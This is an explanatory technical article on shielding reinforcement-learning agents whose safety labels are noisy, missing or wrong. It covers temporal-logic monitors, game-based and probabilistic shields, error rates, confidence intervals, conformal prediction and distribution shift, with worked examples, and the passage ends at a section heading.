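# Shielding reinforcement-learning agents when safety labels are missing or wrong

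## States, labels, safety rules and shields

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. It gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that brings as much reward as possible in the long run. Nothing in this procedure prevents harmful actions. During training the agent has to try actions to learn their effects, and even a trained agent can choose badly in situations it has seldom met. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, sorts the remedies into three groups: designing the reward to favour safe behaviour, adding a separate penalty that training has to keep low, and blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs. Shields,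 the components that block unsafe actions, are attractive because they offer a mathematical guarantee that holds both during and after training.

A shield needs a safety rule, which engineers write in symbols such as "gate open" or "spill ahead". Some device has to determine at every step which symbols are true. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, observe that existing shields either assume perfect perception or require a mathematical model of how observations arise and how the agent interprets them. Cameras and neural classifiers are imperfect, and few engineers can model how a scene turns into an image.

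### The environment and its labels

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S with an initial state, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

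A state can include fine detail, such as a position to the centimetre and the angle of every joint, but safety rules need much coarser facts. An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false in a given state, such as "the gate is open", and AP is the set of propositions that a rule uses. The labelling function L: S → 2^AP maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, where 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Some works also label actions or transitions from one state to the next.

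A car in a gated parking lot can be described with the propositions "open" and "outside". While the car is inside and the gate is shut, the label is the empty set. The label becomes {open} when the gate opens, and {open, outside} once the car has left.

The labelling function is correct by definition, since it expresses what is actually true. The labeller is whatever reads the symbols in practice, such as a contact switch on the gate, a camera with a classifier or a person watching a screen, and it can be wrong. Scarbro and colleagues make the same separation in their model, which describes each moment by the actual state, the observation it produces and the agent's estimate of the state. Perception is perfect if every observation that a state can produce leads the agent to estimate that state correctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain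 Environments*, also distinguish the ground-truth labelling function, which the agent cannot access, from an "abstraction model" that it can query but that may be wrong.

### A safety rule and its monitor

Engineers often write safety rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". X φ means that φ holds at the next step, G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and F φ means that φ holds at some step from now on. φ U ψ means that ψ eventually becomes true and φ holds until then. The weak version, φ W ψ, also allows ψ never to become true, as long as φ holds forever.

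In the technical sense, a rule is a safety rule if every run that breaks it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can undo the violation. "The tank never overflows" is such a rule, but "the robot eventually reaches its destination" is not, because a robot that has not yet arrived might still arrive later.

The rule "do not drive until the gate is open" becomes

¬drive W open.

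A standard procedure translates any LTL safety rule into a finite automaton, here the monitor, which reads one label and one action per step and changes its own state accordingly. For the gate rule it has three states:

- *Waiting*, the initial state. If the label contains "open", the monitor moves to *released*, whatever the action. If the gate is shut and the car does anything other than drive, the monitor stays in *waiting*. If the gate is shut and the car drives, it moves to *error*.
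- *Released*. The monitor stays here for good.
- *Error*. The car has broken the rule, and the monitor stays here for good.

The monitor is needed because the environment's current state does not show whether the gate was open earlier. As worded, the rule has no further effect once the gate has opened, even if the gate shuts again before the car moves. A designer who wants to forbid driving whenever the gate is shut should write G(drive → open) instead. That rule refers to one moment at a time, so its monitor stores nothing about the past and has only one state besides *error*.

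### Finding the safe actions by solving a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI in 2018) presents the construction that most later work on shielded reinforcement learning extends or relaxes. Besides the monitor, the construction requires an abstraction, a small model of the environment that covers every sequence of labels and actions that can occur. The abstraction contains no probabilities and may be crude. It can have finitely many states even when the environment has infinitely many, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as how much energy a heater uses.

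The parking lot needs only three model states: *shut* (car inside, gate shut), *open* (car inside, gate open) and *outside*. The car can push a button or drive. Pushing the button when the gate is shut may or may not open it, and the model records both outcomes as possible. Driving at the shut gate leaves the car inside and the gate shut. Once open, the gate stays open.

Pairing each model state with each monitor state gives the product model. Only four pairs can arise without a violation.

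| Model state, monitor state | Push leads to | Drive leads to | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut, waiting | shut, waiting *or* open, waiting | error | push |
| open, waiting | open, released | outside, released | push, drive |
| open, released | open, released | outside, released | push, drive |
| outside, released | outside, released | outside, released | push, drive |

The last column comes from treating the product as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and an opponent, who stands for everything outside the agent's control, picks one of the outcomes possible in the model. The agent wins if the play never reaches *error*. The opponent represents the worst case, so an outcome that happens once in a million runs counts as much as a common one.

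The solution works backwards. The algorithm starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only *error*. It then adds each state in which every available action has at least one outcome inside the set, and it repeats this until nothing more joins. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the opponent does. In product state g, when the current label is l, the shield allows the actions

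allowed(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next product state. In the parking lot the algorithm stops after one pass. Pushing the button keeps the car out of *error* in the first row, so no state joins the dangerous set, and the shield blocks exactly one thing, driving while the gate is shut and has never been open.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how the backward computation helps when danger is further off. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. The outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The product game has 602 states, and the resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, which would fill a tank at 94 litres to the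 brim if nothing flowed out. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the controller may then be unable to close it in time to prevent an overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield guarantees correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that no run under the shield breaks the rule and that the shield always allows at least one action. (Shields that instead compare each action's risk with a fixed limit can reach a stuck state, in which they allow no action.) Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything seen so far, that action would carry a non-zero probability of a later violation, no matter what the agent did next.

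Both proofs depend on the model and on the labels. They concern the sequence of labels that the labelling function assigns to the states visited, and they assume that the shield reads that same sequence. If the shield instead gets its labels from a separate labeller, the proof of correctness covers only the labels it reports, which may not match the states visited.

The treatment of modelling errors makes this worse in one respect. The construction counts a play as won for the agent as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, which is reasonable because no shield can plan for behaviour outside its model. Suppose the modeller of the parking lot had assumed that a push always opens the gate. The car pushes, and the labeller reports a shut gate, either because the gate has jammed or because the switch has misread it. This one label contradicts the model, so the game counts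 as won, every action leads into the winning region, and the shield no longer stops the car from driving at a shut gate. The looser model in the table avoids this failure because it allows for a push without effect. A careful implementation would also raise an alarm when readings and model disagree.

### Filtering choices beforehand or correcting them afterwards

A shield can restrict the agent's actions at two points in the learning loop. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses one. This creates a new MDP, the product of the environment and the shield with the unsafe actions removed, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. The agent's software has to accept such a list, as versions of proximal policy optimisation, deep Q-learning and other common algorithms do.

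A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks each action the agent chooses, passing safe actions through unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. It works even with a finished policy that nobody can alter, and the agent needs no information about the shield. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer must decide which action to credit with the reward that follows. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the agent's original choice or crediting that choice with the reward the replacement earned. Under either scheme, the agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place. They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for corrections found the best path.

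The choice between the two shields hardly matters when labels are bad. Both compute the allowed actions from the same winning region and the same reading, so if that reading misses a hazard, both allow the same unsafe action.

### Where the labelling function enters

The labelling function does its work in three places, and mistakes have different consequences in each.

Labelling first matters when engineers build the model. The abstraction describes which sequences of labels can follow which actions. Engineers derive it either from their understanding of the equipment, as with the tank, or from recorded data, which must be labelled. If errors in the records add behaviour that never occurs, the opponent in the game gains options and the shield becomes stricter than necessary. If errors leave out behaviour that does occur, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

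At runtime the shield uses the current label twice at every step, to look up the allowed actions and to advance the monitor. An error in the look-up affects one decision, but an error in the monitor can last. Suppose the gate is shut and the switch reports "open" for a single step while the car pushes the button. The monitor moves to *released*, and from then on the shield lets the car drive at a gate that has never been open, however many correct readings follow. The opposite error is mild, since a monitor that misses an open gate stays in *waiting* and catches up at the next correct reading. Li and colleagues note more generally that an early mistake carries forward into all later estimates of the automaton's state, because each estimate builds on the previous one.

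The third place is the goal, which designers often also describe by symbols, such as "outside". The agent has reached the goal when the current labels contain those symbols. The number of steps from a product state to the goal is also a useful planning signal, which a later section develops. Label errors here mostly reduce performance. In an example by Li and colleagues, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot estimates a 60% chance of gold in a cell that actually holds pyrite. If it treats anything above 50% as true, it digs there, registers success and carries the pyrite to the depot.

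*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. The early experiments did not test this limit. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the agent steers a submarine, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the agent only the screen images, while the shield took its inputs (depth, oxygen, number of divers on board) from the simulator's internal state, which a real submarine does not have. The agent never broke the two rules the researchers set.

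### The junction example

The following example will help compare methods later. A robot at a junction can take a short route or a safe route to its goal. The short route takes 2 steps and passes through a cell that contains a spill 10% of the time. The safe route takes 6 steps and never has a spill. Entering the spill is a violation, but the robot continues and still reaches the goal in 2 steps.

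The junction has two possible states, one with a spill on the short route and one without, and the symbol "spill ahead" holds only in the first. The rule is

G(spill ahead → ¬short),

which refers to one moment at a time and so needs no memory. With a perfect labeller, the shield blocks the short route exactly when there is a spill. An agent that takes the short route whenever it may never enters a spill, and its average journey is

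0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 steps.

Without a shield, an agent that always takes the short route needs 2 steps and commits a violation on one journey in ten, while an agent that always takes the safe route needs 6 steps and commits none. Correct labels save an average of 3.6 steps per journey compared with always taking the safe route, and still prevent all violations.

The labeller can make two kinds of error here. If it fails to report a spill (a missed hazard), the robot drives through it. If it reports a spill that is not there (a false alarm), the robot takes the safe route unnecessarily and loses 4 steps. Whoever deploys the robot has to decide how many unnecessary detours to accept for each spill avoided.

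### Three faults in the supply of labels

"Bad labels" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

**Noisy labels.** A labeller is available at runtime, but some of its readings are wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, formalise this by replacing the labelling function with one that gives a probability for each proposition. They describe a sensor by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects a proposition that is true, and its specificity, the probability that it does not report it when it is false. At the junction, the sensor misses a spill with probability 1 − sensitivity and, when there is no spill, raises a false alarm with probability 1 − specificity. A positive reading can be unreliable even when both figures are high. In their example, two cells of a 108-cell office floor contain a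 coffee machine, and the coffee sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. When it fires, the probability that the cell contains a coffee machine is only about 65%, because any of the other 106 cells can produce a false alarm.

Label noise often appears only after the designers have finished. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulates this by training agents with perfect labels until they perform optimally, then corrupting each label with a fixed probability.

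**Labels available only in training.** Correct labels are available while the agent learns, but not afterwards. A simulator can supply them from its internal variables, and people can supply them by looking through recordings. For *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the lead author spent about two and a half hours labelling 1,300 recorded trajectories of a physical robot by hand, marking the frame in each at which the failure began. Hand labelling is practical for a data set of this size, but too slow for a robot that has to decide immediately.

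When safety labels are missing, the usual solution is to train a model to predict them. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) assumes a signal that marks each visited state as safe or unsafe. It trains a neural network to predict this mark inside a world model, a learned simulator in which the agent can try out possible futures, and the shield acts on the predictions. The paper calls its assumption weaker than those of earlier shields because nobody has to write an abstraction by hand, but acknowledges that the formal guarantees are lost. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) also requires no prior knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, and tests its shield on Atari games with safety labels for each state. In both cases the trained predictor can mislabel states, so the problem of missing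 labels becomes one of wrong labels. The error rates measured on training data may also not hold in the places where the robot later works.

With **no labels at all**, no device reads the symbols and nobody has labelled any past data. At the junction, the shield receives the same input whether or not there is a spill. The game-based construction must assume there is a spill, so it blocks the short route every time, which adds 6 steps to each journey. A shield that tolerates a 10% risk allows the short route every time and accepts the spills. Choosing between the two depends on the 10% figure, which also comes from labels, since somebody had to recognise spills to count them.

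Alshiekh and colleagues consider it unavoidable to have some approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when, if the allowed actions depend on the state. Without labels, the designer has to get that information from a bump sensor that registers violations after the fact, a person who labels a small sample, or a general-purpose vision-language model that annotates images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* suggests that a vision-language model could replace hand labelling where a failure is visible in the image. The model's annotations would be noisy, and nobody has yet measured their sensitivity and specificity.

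## Finding out how wrong the labels are

A shield can work with an unreliable labeller if someone has measured how unreliable it is. Suppose the robot at the junction has a camera and a classifier that reports either an alarm, meaning "spill ahead", or "clear". When it reports "clear", the shield needs the probability that there is a spill anyway. That probability depends on how common spills are and on the classifier's error rates, which may not hold if the test images differ from what the robot sees later.

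### Collecting test images

The engineers need images whose true labels come from a better source than the classifier. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues took their true labels from instruments in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026). For one of their three data sets, they used the robot's bumper and its distance to the nearest pedestrian, and checked the labels by hand against video. The images must also be new to the classifier, because it will usually make fewer errors on its training data.

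The test set needs enough hazards. Spills occur on 10% of journeys, so 200 images from random journeys would contain only about 20 spills. The engineers can instead collect 100 images with a spill and 100 without, provided they account for the true frequency in their later calculations.

They should also test the labeller exactly as it will run. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses a vision-language model to label many symbols "True", "False" or "Unknown" in a single query. According to the paper, separate queries would probably give more accurate labels but would take much longer. Error rates measured with separate queries would therefore not apply to the single-query version.

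### Counting errors in a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows how often each true state produces each reading. For the junction it might look like this:

| True state | Alarm | "Clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Spill (100 images) | 90 | 10 |
| No spill (100 images) | 5 | 95 |

Each row of the table gives an error rate. The classifier misses 10% of spills and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear cells. The table would need a third column if the labeller could also answer "unknown".

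The shield has to reason in the other direction, from the reading to the state. In 1,000 journeys there are 100 spills, of which 90 cause an alarm and 10 a "clear" reading. The 900 journeys without a spill produce 45 alarms and 855 "clear" readings. Bayes' rule expresses the same count as a formula:

P(spill | clear) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.16%

P(spill | alarm) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 66.7%

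In the table, 90 of 95 alarms (94.7%) are correct, but only because the engineers made half the images show spills. Reading down the columns would therefore give the wrong answer.

A single accuracy figure is a poor substitute for the matrix. At the junction, this classifier is right 94.5% of the time, but a broken one that always reports "clear" is right 90% of the time. *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen systems that judge whether a robot completed its task, reports balanced accuracy for this reason. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 92.5% for the working classifier and 50% for the broken one.

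With several symbols the full matrix grows quickly, since ten symbols allow 1,024 different labels. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measure only the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for each proposition p. They then multiply across propositions:

P(reported label | true label) = ∏ₚ P(reported value of p | true value of p).

Ten symbols then need 20 rates. The product is valid only if, given the true label, an error on one symbol doesn't make an error on another more likely. This condition fails if glare hides the whole scene. Parac and Ardon partly compensate by separately estimating which symbols can be true together.

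Small error rates also add up across symbols. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a robot-arm experiment where each scene has 11 symbols to read, and notes that one wrong truth value can make planning fail. If each symbol were right 98% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 80% of scenes.

### Putting an interval around an error rate

Ten misses in 100 images do not show that the miss rate is exactly 10%, because a true rate of 7% or 14% could easily produce the same count. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k errors in n images it runs from

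BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1) to BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k).

BetaInv(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q, and α is the accepted chance that the interval fails to contain the true rate. With α = 0.05, k = 10 and n = 100, the interval is about 4.9% to 17.6%. There would be a 2.5% chance of ten or more misses if the true rate were at the lower end, and the same chance of ten or fewer if it were at the upper end.

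Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson interval because their later proof needs an interval that is valid at every sample size. It is wider than the Wilson interval, a common alternative, but it always contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. The Wilson interval can fall short of that level, especially when the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

At the junction, the interval for the miss rate puts the chance of a spill after a "clear" reading between 0.57% and 2.0%. A shield with a risk threshold of 1% would allow the short route at 0.57% and block it at 2.0%, so a cautious designer uses the higher figure. The false-alarm rate matters much less here. Five false alarms in 100 images give an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, but across that interval the chance of a spill after "clear" varies only from 1.12% to 1.24%. Additional effort should therefore go into images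 of spills.

A perfect test result still leaves some doubt about the miss rate. If the classifier misses none of 100 spill images, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate still reaches up to 3.6%. Bringing that upper limit below 1% takes 368 spill images without a miss. If the classifier misses 100 spills in 1,000, the interval runs from about 8.2% to 12.0%.

When a shield relies on many rates, each interval has to hold with higher confidence. The aircraft-taxiing model that Scarbro and Mangal use has 16 states and 16 possible readings, which makes 256 rates. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. To be 95% sure that all 256 hold, each may fail with a probability of only about 0.0002. This is stricter than necessary, because the estimates in one row come from the same images and tend to be right or wrong together.

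All these figures hold only if the images are independent. If the 100 spill images show ten spills, each photographed ten times, the true uncertainty may be close to that of ten images. Farooq and colleagues have 34,912 frames but base their main statistical comparisons on the 25 recordings the frames come from.

### Taking a second reading

A robot that is unsure can take another picture. If errors in the two pictures are independent, two "clear" readings reduce the chance of a spill to

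(0.1 × 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.95²) = 0.12%.

But a classifier that misses a thin film of water in one picture will probably miss it again in a picture taken a tenth of a second later. If the second reading always matches the first, the chance stays at 1.16%. If the classifier misses half of the same spills again, the chance is about 0.6%, five times the figure for independent errors.

Engineers can measure how often the classifier repeats its errors by photographing each test spill twice, as the robot would, and counting the spills it misses both times. If the classifier misses 10% of spills, then in 100 spills independent errors would produce about one double miss, while errors that always repeat would produce ten. Repeated errors are less likely if the second reading comes from a different viewing angle or another kind of sensor. This test matters for every shield that combines readings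 over time, because a shield that wrongly assumes independent errors will assign high confidence to its combined readings too quickly.

### Checking reported probabilities

Many classifiers report a probability for each class. Converting that probability to a yes or no with a 50% cut-off treats 51% and 99% the same. Parac and colleagues describe an earlier method by Verginis and colleagues (2024) that uses such a cut-off but keeps improving its estimate of the labelling function as the agent gains experience. The update relies on the agent visiting the same state repeatedly, which rarely happens when states are continuous.

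A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of all images for which it reports an 80% chance of a spill, about 80% should contain one. Farooq and colleagues use two standard measures of the mismatch. They sort N predictions into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence, the probability of the predicted class. In each bin they compare the average confidence, conf, with the share of correct predictions, acc:

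ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

ECE stands for expected calibration error and MCE for maximum calibration error. Suppose 150 of 200 predictions have an average confidence of 98% and are right 96% of the time, while the other 50 have an average confidence of 90% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the MCE is 0.30.

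Either figure can look good even when the classifier is badly wrong about spills, because most images show clear floor. For a shield, it is more useful to count how many images with a reported spill probability below the risk threshold actually contain a spill. With a threshold of 1%, this check needs hundreds of images that fall below the threshold.

A classifier's reported probability also depends on how common spills were in the images used to calibrate it. If half of those images show spills, the classifier may report 50% for an ambiguous image. But if spills are present at the junction only 10% of the time, the correct probability for the same image there is 10%. A shield that skips this correction will block the short route too often.

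### Building prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a prediction set. It works with any classifier and does not require the reported probabilities to be calibrated. A common version has four steps:

1. Collect n calibration images with true labels, none of them from the training data.
2. Give each image a score, 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
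3. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score, calculated in the same way, does not exceed the cut-off.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, an image's set contains every label with a reported probability of at least 30%. An image with 98% for "clear" gives the set {clear}, and one with 60% for "clear" and 40% for "spill" gives {clear, spill}. Scarbro and colleagues use such sets in a shield that allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set.

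The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The guarantee is an average over all images, which is a serious weakness when hazards are rare. Spills occur on 10% of journeys, so a procedure that always outputs {clear} includes the true label 90% of the time and meets a 90% guarantee, but it misses every spill. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each true label, so that the guarantee holds for spills alone. This again requires enough images of spills.

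Unlike a confusion matrix, conformal prediction needs no estimate of how common each state is and no error rate for each state. But the set {clear, spill} does not show which of the two is more likely, and the shield cannot combine successive sets by Bayes' rule without further measurements. To analyse their complete system, Scarbro and colleagues measure how often each true state leads to each possible set, which gives a confusion matrix with sets as its columns. They test on 15% of 5,500 images, or about 55 for each of the 15 states. Even a state with no errors in 55 images could have an error rate of up to 6.5%, so the probabilities in that analysis are uncertain.

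### When the robot visits different states from the test data

A shield changes where the agent goes, so it also changes which images the classifier receives. Scarbro and colleagues point out that their safety guarantee would follow directly if the calibration images had the same distribution as the images the shielded agent encounters. But the first calibration data come from an unshielded agent that acts at random. They suggest building a shield from these data, collecting new data with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

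Scarbro and Mangal separate two causes of the mismatch. Control-based shift occurs when a different policy visits states in different proportions, but each state still produces each reading with the same probability. The rows of a confusion matrix therefore remain correct, though overall accuracy and the coverage of a prediction set can change. Deployment shift occurs when those probabilities change, for example because the new building has a shinier floor.

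The rows remain correct only if the states are detailed enough. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of spills when the robot approaches from the north and 30% when it approaches from the east, where a window causes glare. During random test drives, 80% of approaches are from the north, and the overall miss rate is 10%. Under the trained policy, the robot approaches from the east 80% of the time. This raises the miss rate to 25% and the chance of a spill after a "clear" reading to 2.8%, even though the classifier and the building haven't changed. Engineers can prevent this by recording the direction of approach as part of the state and measuring the classifier's error rates separately for each direction.

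The shield can also increase the share of hazards the robot meets that are hard to recognise. It steers the robot away from hazards the labeller recognises, so those the robot still meets at close range are mostly ones the labeller missed from further away. Random test drives contain fewer such cases.

Confidence intervals offer only limited protection against deployment shift. Scarbro and Mangal note that an interval allows the rate in use to differ from the measured one, which helps as long as the new rate falls inside it. But the interval's width depends on the number of test images, not on how different the new floor is, so a new site needs new test images.

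### Measurements of vision-language models

General-purpose vision-language models are attractive labellers because they can recognise a symbol from a written description, without training at the site. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that their error rates varied widely.

Farooq and colleagues tested how well three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) could classify scenes from robot navigation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. They tried 96 combinations of model, input and number of past frames. The best accuracy was 73.4%, but 71.6% of the frames were safe, so always answering "safe" would have scored almost as well. No combination correctly classified more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. With 32 frames of video, Qwen2.5-VL correctly classified 92% of the safe frames, 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones.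 Adding the robot's motion data and laser distances raised its accuracy on potentially unsafe frames to 50%.

Differing definitions may explain part of this failure. The true label "unsafe" meant a distance below a threshold of 0.35 to 0.6 metres, depending on the data set, while the prompt mentioned only contact, unavoidable collision or "extreme proximity". The researchers left out the distances to avoid revealing the labelling rule. A model that applied a different threshold for "extreme" would fail this test even if it interpreted the scene correctly. Even so, a shield that used these answers would miss almost every unsafe frame unless it also treated "potentially unsafe" as an alarm.

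*I-FailSense* (2025) tested models on recordings of a simulated robot arm that either had or had not followed its instruction. Success was the positive class, so a false positive was a missed failure. With a single camera view, GPT-4o had a precision of 81%, a recall of 25% and an accuracy of 58%. These figures imply that it missed about 6% of the failures and raised false alarms on three quarters of the successes. Qwen2.5-VL had a precision of 63% and a recall of 92%, which implies that it missed nearly 60% of the failures on the same recordings.

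Parac and Ardon got better results by using a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, and asking it about one symbol at a time. They trained agents for twelve tasks, once with the model's labels and once with perfect ones. Success rates were about equal in eleven tasks. In the twelfth, which required closing and locking a drawer and a window, success fell from 97% with perfect labels to 53% with the model's. It was the only task that depended on recognising a closed drawer and window, which the model labelled least reliably. The drop shows why each symbol needs its own test. These agents used the measured error rates to allow for labelling mistakes. The comparison counted completed tasks, so it does not give a rate of safety violations.

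### Labels that are random but correct

Some work on temporal-logic rules uses a "probabilistically labelled" Markov decision process, in which labels occur at random but the agent always observes them correctly, so it does not model a noisy labeller. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) uses a function P_L(x, ℓ) for the probability that label ℓ occurs in state x. For example, a person may be in a room at some times and not at others. The agent does not know these probabilities in advance, but it knows its current state and which label has occurred. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same assumptions.

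In such a model the junction can be a single state, with the label {spill ahead} 10% of the time and the empty label otherwise. Hasanbeig and colleagues make the current label part of the product state, next to the environment state and the automaton state. The probability of moving to x′ with label ℓ′ after action a is then

P(x, a, x′) · P_L(x′, ℓ′).

The robot sees the label before it chooses, so it does as well as it would with a perfect labeller, averaging 2.4 steps with no violations.

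A robot that follows the imperfect classifier's readings takes the short route on 86.5% of journeys. It needs 2.54 steps on average and drives through a spill on one journey in 100. An engineer who modelled the classifier's readings as random labels, with an alarm 13.5% of the time, would calculate a violation probability of zero, because the calculation would compare the robot's actions with the reported labels and the robot never takes the short route after an alarm. The model gives the correct 1% only if it contains the true state and the reading as separate variables, linked by the confusion matrix.

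## Computing which actions to allow with probabilistic model checking

The game-based shield of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a floor where each movement carries a tiny risk of slipping, its winning region would be empty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that allow a small probability of violation instead. These shields use probabilistic model checking to calculate the risk of each action from a model with known transition probabilities. We assume for now that the labels are correct and that the shield always has access to the current state.

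### The lowest achievable risk

Let x be a state of the product model, which records both the environment's state and the monitor's, and let U be the set of product states in which the monitor is in *error*. V_k(x) is the lowest probability of reaching U within k steps from x that any choice of actions can achieve. It follows from a recursion:

V_k(x) = 1 if x is in U,

V_0(x) = 0 if x is not in U,

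V_k(x) = minₐ Σ_x′ P(x, a, x′) · V_{k−1}(x′) otherwise.

The algorithm computes V_0 for all states, then V_1, and so on. The risk of taking action a now, with a lookahead of n steps, is

risk_n(x, a) = Σ_x′ P(x, a, x′) · V_{n−1}(x′),

and the shield allows a if risk_n(x, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the risk threshold. Scarbro and colleagues use this rule, except that they count the n steps from the state after the action. They obtain each risk with a separate query to PRISM, a widely used model checker.

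Jansen and colleagues give two reasons for a finite lookahead. Over an unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so it would not distinguish between actions. Errors in the model also accumulate as the calculation looks further ahead. However, a lookahead of n steps ignores a danger n + 1 steps away.

### Two icy cells

A robot has to cross two icy cells, one after the other. In each cell it can drive fast, which makes it slip into danger with probability 5%, or slowly, which reduces this to 1%. After the second cell it is safe. With a lookahead of two steps or more, the recursion gives these risks:

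| Cell | Action | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | slow | 0.01 | 1% |
| second | fast | 0.05 | 5% |
| first | slow | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 | 1.99% |
| first | fast | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 | 5.95% |

Both calculations for the first cell use 1% for the second, because the recursion assumes that the robot will continue as safely as it can. A threshold of λ = 6% therefore allows the robot to drive fast in the first cell. When it reaches the second cell, the earlier risk is in the past, and driving fast there scores only 5%, so the shield allows that too. A robot that drives fast in both cells slips with probability

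1 − 0.95² = 9.75%,

although every action it took was within the 6% limit.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

The rule above compares each risk with a fixed number, so its threshold is absolute. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available and allows a if

δ · risk(x, a) ≤ min_b risk(x, b).

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one action available. An absolute threshold can block every action. At λ = 1.5%, for example, it blocks both speeds in the first icy cell, because even slow driving has a risk of 1.99%. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because some states have no low-risk action, and the agent must still act there.

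A drawback of the relative threshold is that it sets no upper limit on risk. If the safest action in some state has a 50% risk, a shield with δ = 0.6 also allows an action with an 83% risk. If one action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that has some. The rule can also block an action that is less risky than one it allows in another state. On the ice, δ = 0.3 allows fast driving in the first cell, where it is three times as risky as slow driving, but blocks it in the second, where its risk is lower but five times that of slow driving.

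Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested the relative shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. All four test environments had a zero-risk policy, so the shield blocked every risky choice. They also tested a version that limits the difference between the two risks rather than their ratio. In many cases, this version either behaved as if there were no shield or blocked as much as the game-based shield, and they found its parameter hard to tune.

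### Computing the risks before or during operation

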